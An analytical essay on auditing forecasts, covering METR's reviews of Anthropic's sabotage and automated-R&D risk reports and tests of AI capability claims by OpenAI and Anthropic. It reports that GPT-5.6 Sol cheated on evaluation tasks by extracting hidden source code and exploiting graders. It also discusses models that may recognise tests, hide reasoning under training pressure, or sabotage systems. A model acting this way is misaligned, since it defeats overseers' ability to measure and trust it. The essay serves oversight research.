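Swinfield and colleagues recommend dropping the advance forecast and issuing credits only after comparing each project with matched forests over the same years. Developers would wait no longer for credits than they do now, because they already have to measure the loss inside the project first. Crediting methods for tree planting and improved forest management have begun to work this way. The change would also make audits more useful, because an auditor with the published maps and code could repeat the whole calculation and try other reasonable comparison areas.

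The drawback is that developers couldn't know in advance how many credits a given reduction would earn, which would make it harder to raise money, and they would have far fewer credits to sell. Someone could also deliberately degrade the comparison areas to make a project look better, as West and colleagues warned in 2023. That would be fairly easy if the comparison were one neighbouring forest and much harder if it were thousands of small plots scattered across a country.

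## Anthropic's risk reports: outside review by METR

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, forecasts the damage that its own products might cause, whereas carbon developers forecast the damage that would happen without their projects. Its published risk reports typically conclude that a named model poses a very low risk of a particular kind of catastrophe. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the non-profit METR reviewed three of these conclusions and agreed with all of them. In the third review, METR also found that Anthropic's report didn't contain enough evidence to support the conclusion.

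### A company's forecast of its own risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophe. Two involve chemical or biological weapons. The third is sabotage, in which a model uses its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. The fourth is automated research and development (R&D), in which AI speeds up a technical field so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or gives models with dangerous goals the means to cause a disaster. Anthropic rated this fourth risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and for its weaker models.

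These ratings are forecasts because they concern what the models could do once people use them. Anthropic's separate reports on sabotage also cover later models within a stated scope, as long as certain claims remain true, so that part is a conditional forecast. In March 2026 METR asked for another condition, that no other major AI developer use a Claude model at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's.

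Anthropic benefits from a low risk rating. It judged that its models fell below the threshold at which it recommends extra safeguards against automated R&D, so it didn't have to adopt them. It also knows far more about its models than any outsider does.

Waiting for the outcome is a poor test of a "very low" rating. Suppose one analyst thinks a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and another thinks the chance is 5%. If the year passes safely, the likelihood ratio between their views is

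0.999 / 0.95 = 1.05

The safe year hardly favours either analyst, so a reviewer has to examine the evidence behind the rating.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, mainly tests what AI models can do without human help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, and it grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

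### Why Anthropic rated the R&D risk very low

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was far from being able to automate AI research. It treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, expecting a model to become dangerous there first. By this reasoning, if Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, the risk from automated R&D in any field was very low.

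Most of the argument depended on the claim about entry-level researchers, and Anthropic's tests could no longer establish it. For one internal set of research tasks, Anthropic had set 0.6 as the limit for ruling out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, though the score doesn't prove that the model could do the job. On most tasks in another internal set, the model scored at or near the maximum. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

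That left a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that none thought it could. Staff said the model couldn't manage ambiguous work lasting a week and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The median was 100%, so at least half of those who gave an estimate thought it had at least doubled their output.

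### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on private material as well as the published report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. METR thought this material made it more likely that the risk was low, but still not certain enough to call the risk very low.

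The lowest answer staff could give to the main survey question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. To support a rating of "very low", a survey has to distinguish 40% from 1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Three said the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and two thought it already did. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been answering a different question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen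 only summaries.

Following up only on the high answers can bias the result even without pressure. Suppose two people tick "likely" by mistake and two others tick "unlikely" by mistake. If the company checks only the "likely" answers, it will correct the mistakes that make the model look dangerous and leave the ones that make it look safe.

The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule in or out, and the main question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge the limits of a model they had used only briefly. METR's randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately assess how AI affects their work.

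Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument. First, the argument for Opus 4.6 addressed only full automation, but AI could greatly accelerate AI research without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose what to study. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover both cases, with a threshold for models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of leading research teams. Second, Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as a proxy for other fields. METR thought the proxy was probably sound, but wanted evidence that AI wouldn't become dangerous sooner in fields such as cybersecurity or biology.

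METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR judged that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR's review contains no "critical" issues, which METR defines as issues severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. But METR explains that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might then have classed some issues as critical. The absence of critical issues therefore reflects METR's view of Opus 4.6 more than its view of the report.

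The outside evidence also arrived too late to inform the release of Opus 4.6, since part of it came from the release itself. Readers could not apply METR's agreement to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newer and more capable model, because both the report and the review exclude it.

### Two corrections to the report

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, one covering the report as it stood and one assuming that Anthropic would make two corrections in response.

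The more important correction concerned the claim that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that one person gave no direct answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups. METR missed this in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. The error came out only when Anthropic shared more detail about the follow-ups.

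The other correction added the word "modest". Anthropic had asked staff to assume modest improvements in scaffolding and tools, but its report left the word out, which made their answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were.

Neither correction added evidence about the model, and METR reached the same verdict in both versions. METR (2026) recommends the original version. That seems right, because the updated one mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix, and a reader judging Anthropic's next survey would want to know about the miscount.

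### The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

METR's two earlier reviews concerned sabotage. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic says it wrote as practice for possible duties under its own safety policy. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a report on Opus 4.6. The table compares both with METR's later review of automated R&D.

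| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated R&D |
| Main private evidence | Unredacted report, internal review, written assurances, one staff interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, internal review, monitoring results |
| Time | 20 August to 28 October | 11 February to 4 March | 6 March to 27 April |
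| Redactions in Anthropic's report | Justified on balance | Five, all broadly accepted | None submitted for METR's comment |
| Anthropic's control over the review | Checked it before publication, changed nothing | Could veto it, had one point reworded | Could veto it, redacted nothing |
| METR on the risk level | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| METR on the evidence | Sufficient overall | Weak in several places | Inadequate |

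In the October review, METR's questions led Anthropic to re-examine a claim about how it had trained its model. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. People can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but training that penalises suspicious reasoning may teach the model to hide it. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. By the final version, METR's list of significant issues had fallen from six to three.

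METR tried to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

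The March review took three weeks, compared with about ten for the first. METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from simulated situations in which a model with dangerous goals might misbehave. If a model can tell that a situation is artificial, it may behave well whatever its goals are, so good behaviour is weak evidence that its goals are safe. METR also said it would have been less confident about the risk if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

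METR had also criticised the staff survey in March, calling for tougher tests of what the model could do. Anthropic's case on sabotage also relied on tests of the model's behaviour and on security measures, so the survey's weakness mattered less there. The conclusion on automated R&D had little support besides the survey.

METR largely accepted Anthropic's redactions. In 2025 it advised Anthropic to summarise some of the missing technical information, and Anthropic at least disclosed in the final report that METR had seen an estimate of the growth in computing power. In March METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. In May there were no specific redactions to assess, but much of the evidence had never been in the report. Readers can't spot such omissions the way they can spot redactions, and METR didn't judge whether the omissions were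 appropriate.

### How much METR's approval is worth

METR's rejection of the evidence in May should make its acceptance of other arguments more convincing. Suppose a reader thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be strict or lenient. A strict reviewer accepts 20% of poorly supported arguments and a lenient one accepts 90%, so the reader expects the reviewer to accept 55% of them. The reviewer then rejects a poorly supported argument. A strict reviewer was eight times as likely to do that, so the reader should now be 89% confident that the reviewer is strict, and should expect only about 28% of poorly supported arguments to be accepted. If both kinds of reviewer accept 95% of well-supported arguments, the likelihood ratio of the next acceptance rises from about 1.7 (0.95 / 0.55) to about 3.4 (0.95 / 0.28).

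This applies to METR's verdicts on evidence, but METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk all three times. The risk may well have been very low each time, and a strict reviewer would then have agreed too, so the record doesn't show how often METR would accept a false claim of low risk. Criticising the evidence was also relatively easy in May, because METR could add that the model seemed harmless in this respect. It would be much harder to tell a company that a model already in public use was dangerous.

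Anthropic can veto a review, so readers may see only the ones it can tolerate. It allowed a very critical one to be published, which is some reassurance. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the March and May reviews, that the work was under way, so people could have noticed a missing review if Anthropic had blocked either one. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not veto a whole review.

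### Reviewing a company's case and building an independent one

When METR published the 2025 review, it distinguished such reviews from what it called holistic third-party assessment. In a review, the developer sets out its evidence and arguments, and METR criticises them. In a holistic assessment, METR would build its own case about the risk and might consider entirely different dangers.

A reviewer who starts from the company's case can find a bad survey or a missing step, but is less likely to notice a danger the company never considered. The reviewer also depends on the company's honesty, as Kilborn did at Busang. METR acknowledged in 2025 that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. In May 2026 METR was in a stronger position because it had its own tests of Opus 4.6.

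METR said that its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which it reported in 2023, should not be considered an audit of either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and never had the final version of GPT-4.

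The later reviews do count as forecast audits in the broad sense. METR had more access by then and published detailed criticism. But it still worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and all three reviews appeared after the models were in public use.

### Who controls what METR publishes

METR came closer to an independent assessment in early 2026, when it examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without the companies' knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full chain of thought, and to a wide range of private information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

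The companies did control what METR disclosed about them. After METR wrote each company a private report, the company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave at any point before approving its information, without anyone announcing it. Readers therefore know that four companies took part, but not whether any others joined and then withdrew. Under Anthropic's veto, by contrast, METR could still have told people that a review existed.

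METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and contested relatively few redactions. It said that its need for good working relationships had affected these decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for supporters, METR wrote that the project let it state a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That may describe the evidence fairly, but METR warned in the report itself that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

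Between August and October 2026 METR examined Anthropic more closely, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of the terms in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic provided results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff, but withheld relevant information in a few cases. In May METR had recommended that Anthropic report measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, and it now had access to similar data.

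In return, Anthropic could redact anything. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still describe its access, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, as some did. It published its central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but outsiders can check only part of the basis for it. They have to trust METR's judgement on the rest, so METR's independence matters more here than it would if anyone could examine the evidence.

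News coverage of the redactions was also confusing. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung* (2026), a German radio item, said that, according to METR, Anthropic had revised the report's content. This is probably a mistranslation of "redacted". The difference matters because removing evidence makes a verdict harder to check, but the verdict could change if the company rewrites the text.

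### Payment, access and the power to force a change

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies including Anthropic give it access to models and free use of them. It relies on donors instead, and told them in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat before the reform, METR therefore doesn't depend on the companies for fees.

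But METR still depends on the companies for access. If it offends a company, it could lose access to the next unreleased model, much as a carbon auditor who offends a developer may lose the next contract. Donors might then find METR less useful too. An AI company that dislikes METR can decline to take part, whereas a plant under Gujarat's reformed system could not turn away a strict auditor.

Some newer arrangements also involve payment. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. It named the consulting firm Accenture as the first and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that people in this role shouldn't have other significant business with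 the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money, and it accepts that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

METR cannot compel Anthropic to provide a document or an interview, correct a report, run a better survey or delay a model. Anthropic has still made changes voluntarily, including the revision on chain-of-thought training in 2025. But correcting a sentence is easy, and none of METR's three reviews asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, so its response to a more burdensome request is unknown.

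In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the work was yet going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to the financial news service Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. METR had criticised the company for leaving out the possibility of faster research without full automation in February. The August report doesn't show that the February rating was wrong, because it also covered newer models.

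The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the report.

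## Forecasts of AI capability: what an auditor could test

METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports concerned models that Anthropic already had. AI developers also forecast when they will have more capable ones. These forecasts should be easier to score than a carbon baseline, because someone can test the model when the date arrives. But the score means little unless the developer says in advance what the model must do and lets someone else judge whether the model did it. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met a target on time, but it had set the target, written the definition and taken the measurements itself.

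### Timeline estimates in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, asks developers for forecasts. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code normally divides each major risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company then estimates when it will have "a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. For example, a company whose best model can find flaws in small programs might estimate when it will have one that can break into a well-defended network unaided.

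The company has to justify its estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. A range of dates or a probability distribution is optional, so the company could probably comply with something as loose as "within the next few years". The Code also treats information about future developments as "subject to change", which is reasonable because forecasters should update when they learn something new. But a company could keep revising its estimate until the week before the model arrives, and the last version would look very accurate, so an auditor would need every version. The Code helps with this, because companies must log and explain each change to the document that contains the estimates, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

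Nobody has to compare old estimates with what happened. Companies must review the document at least once a year, but the review covers whether their procedures are adequate and whether they followed them. The rules on safety margins come closest to requiring a comparison, because the margins should allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. An official could cite that phrase when asking a company how accurate its earlier estimates were.

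### OpenAI's automated research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company's best-known targets in October 2025: September 2026 for an AI assistant that could work at the level of a research intern, and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

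The published definition had been fairly stable. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had also described tasks that would take a person a few days, though it called the system an "autonomous" intern. The descriptions are compatible because human interns also take direction, but people could still disagree about how much help the system may have.

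OpenAI's main evidence came from its researchers' everyday use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at their tasks, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once.

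A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives success rates for tasks done without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Even the longer tasks take at most one working day, whereas the definition includes tasks that take several days.

Whether OpenAI met its target therefore depends on what "can carry out" means. If an intern is a system that usually finishes a day's work alone, OpenAI still didn't have one in October. If it's a system that sometimes finishes such work with help, OpenAI may have had one months before September. The claim could well be true on a reasonable reading, but the definition doesn't specify a success rate, so an outsider can't show that it's false.

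### What an auditor would need to confirm the claim

An auditor would first need a fixed set of tasks, because researchers choose which work to give the agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of its reported gains.

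The auditor would also need the tasks that OpenAI left out of its September figures because their outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the success rate without the uncertain ones is 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%.

Someone would then have to check the classifier. Skilled researchers could grade a random sample of tasks without seeing the classifier's results, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings. A sample of 200 would give the success rate to within about 7 percentage points. The researchers would need the full record of each task, including every human intervention. They would also need some evidence that the time estimates were right, so that they could exclude any "three-day" task that a good researcher could finish in an afternoon.

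OpenAI's other evidence is about which help its researchers prefer. In July Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose the company's latest announced model over a human research intern for most tasks. In a later internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is good evidence that the agents are useful, but it doesn't show that they meet the definition, because a researcher might prefer a fast, tireless assistant even if it fails most multi-day tasks.

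OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing still adds a workday to this count. As eWeek points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

### Turning a target into a forecast

OpenAI says the AI researcher it is aiming for in 2028 would help advance "deep learning and alignment" while people supervise it. Many tools already do that. The company has given no probability of success, and a target isn't quite a forecast. Managers may set a date they have only an even chance of meeting, because it makes people work harder.

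An auditor could score a forecast like this: "There is a 70% chance that by 31 March 2028 one of our models will complete, without human help, at least half of a sealed set of 100 research tasks. Each task will have taken skilled researchers three to five days, and an evaluator we did not choose will grade the results." The forecast includes a probability, a test, a date and an outside grader. It also has a pass mark, which the intern target lacked.

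The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, where a lower number is better:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A company that gives a model a 70% chance of passing a test scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. A sceptic who says 40% scores 0.36 if it passes and 0.16 if it fails. One result can't establish which of them is the better forecaster, since events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten.

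An auditor needs many forecasts, which is one reason to score each capability separately. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A company that forecast 57% for all three would be almost exactly right on average, but 12 points too low on communication and 14 too high on infrastructure. If infrastructure is the bottleneck, the average would make the company look closer to automating research than it is.

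Companies shouldn't choose the units themselves, since they could split the work into pieces that suit them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has proposed a standard list of tasks in AI research, modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. OpenAI already uses a version of it to classify its agents' work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results.

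Suppose a company gives a range for each of 20 capabilities and says that each range has an 80% chance of containing the result. If that is right, about 16 results should fall inside their ranges. If the errors were also independent, the chance of eight or fewer falling inside would be about 1 in 10,000. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because one improvement in the underlying model can raise its performance on all 20 tasks at once, so even 20 misses in the same year may have a single cause.

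### Who scores the forecast, and against what

Several graders have already assessed *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The AI Futures Project checked its own early predictions and found that progress had been slower than it expected. This finding is fairly credible because the forecasters had no obvious reason to understate their own accuracy.

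In November 2026, two outsiders reached opposite conclusions about the *AI 2027* scenario. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argued that it greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap was growing. Zvi Mowshowitz looked at METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and judged that progress was several months ahead of the scenario.

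Naam and Mowshowitz could both be right, because they scored different outcomes. Naam scored the length of task that an agent can finish at work, while Mowshowitz scored how fast a company's models improve. If they could choose between these outcomes afterwards, a forecaster would choose the one that made the forecast look right, and a critic who wanted it to fail would choose the one that made it look wrong. The outcome therefore has to be fixed before anyone knows the result.

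The Forecasting Research Institute separates forecasting from scoring more cleanly. It collects forecasts from panels of experts and practised forecasters, then scores them itself. It has found that its panels tended to underestimate AI progress. An outsider can repeat the scoring for questions that name a public benchmark, but would need OpenAI's help to score a question that depends on OpenAI's internal data.

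### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

Even with a named test and an outside scorer, the result may be too uncertain to score a forecast. METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one.

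The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR used for grading. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
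| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

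There's a case for each rule. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense as a test of honest performance. But the rule may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly. And for someone worried about an AI that breaks out of its restrictions, the skill the model used to cheat is itself a dangerous capability.

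The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. Business Standard reports METR's finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, the choice of rule shifts the result by about 32 months of progress, or about 16 months even if the horizon now doubles twice as fast. A company's forecast of a 40-hour horizon by June 2026 would have been far too high under one rule and too low under the others.

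Fixing the rule in advance removes that choice but not the rest of the uncertainty. Under METR's standard rule, the interval from 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings. Suppose the measurement errors form a bell curve of that width on a scale of doublings, and an auditor passes any forecast within a factor of two of the measured figure. A forecast that is exactly right will pass about 81% of the time. One that is wrong by a factor of two will pass about 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

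0.81 / 0.50 = 1.6

A pass would raise a reader's confidence in the exact forecast over the wrong one from 50% to about 62%. Tightening the tolerance to half a doubling raises the likelihood ratio to about 2.1, but the auditor then fails more than half of the exact forecasts. Even a fully independent audit cannot distinguish forecasts that differ by much less than the measurement error.

The uncertainty in these estimates has grown as models have improved. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval was under five times the bottom, compared with eight times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR has little left to measure its upper limit with, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains about another model.

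METR could add harder tasks, but its existing tasks are already open to dispute. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that nearly two-thirds of the tasks in one of METR's main sources could be contaminated in some way, and that solutions to about a third are in models' training data. A model might have memorised those solutions. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, which often depends on other people and has no clear end point. This may be why AI looks much less impressive in Naam's workplace data than on the benchmark.

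Even so, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far beyond existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and extrapolating a trend is itself a forecast. The judgement seems sensible, but it is weaker evidence than a working measurement would have been.

### Indexes that companies compile about themselves

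Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

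A model that rates other models' work may share their blind spots, just as a second engineer at Busang would have relied on the same salted samples as the first. It may also give more credit after the company updates it, which would raise the index even if nothing else changed. An auditor could test for this by giving the same February tasks to the old rater, the new rater and a few experienced researchers. If the new rater gave Claude much more credit than the old one for the same work, part of the rise in the index would come from the change of rater.

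Anyone who forecast Anthropic's progress only from its staff's ratings of their own productivity would expect far too much. METR found that employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast on benchmarks as before October 2025. Both estimates could be accurate, because researchers may be much faster at some tasks and then wait for computing power or for someone's decision.

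METR's estimate of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In August, Anthropic had said it didn't believe AI was yet doubling the speed of its research. METR's estimate can't settle whether this had changed by October, because the interval extends well to either side of two and the estimate also covers faster progress from other causes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Nobody can accurately forecast when a company will cross a threshold if people still disagree afterwards about whether it has.

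*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of a capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which created the index, put the frontier trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. That is an increase of about 17%, compared with 90% for Anthropic. The companies use different versions of the index and compare different periods, so the gap may exaggerate the real difference. Still, a single forecast for "AI progress" could easily be wrong about both companies.

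### Who can demand evidence or act on it

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers, test their models and impose fines. But the Commission says that for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that submits a justified estimate on time has complied, even if the estimate is off by three years. Auditors were able to approve inflated carbon baselines because of the same gap between compliance and accuracy. A company can also withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, though the Act would still apply to it.

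The Code requires companies to offer enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where available. A company normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. METR had much less protection at Anthropic, which could veto a review or redact anything. But the access covers models already on the market, and companies don't have to provide it for a model they consider as safe as an earlier one. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, so an evaluator who relied on the Code would not have seen most of the evidence until later.

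The AI Office may also lack the people to use its powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety staff of 100. Without such a unit, the Office might not examine companies' timeline estimates until the dates had passed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so it is mainly a compliance law. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It could produce good audits of procedure, but nobody can enforce it in court, and those provisions don't require anyone to check forecasts.

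Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. OpenAI wants a law that would require AI companies to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Such a law would give outsiders more numbers to compare with forecasts, but they would have to rely on the companies' own reporting unless someone else could check it.

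### Four levels of access

METR has proposed a way for developers to work with it on evidence about internal AI development, including how much automation is speeding up that development. Outside evaluators have already had several levels of access, and each level lets them test a different part of a forecast.

| Access | Example | What an auditor could test | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
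| Released model only | METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 | Whether the released model has the forecast capability | When the company first had it |
| Model and raw reasoning, supplied by the company | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The same, plus whether the model cheated | Most of the data behind the forecast |
| Internal data and staff interviews | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | The forecast's inputs, and results for unreleased models | Whatever the company withholds |
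| Continuing access inside the company | Six METR staff at Anthropic | Potentially, every version of a forecast as staff write it | Depends on the terms |

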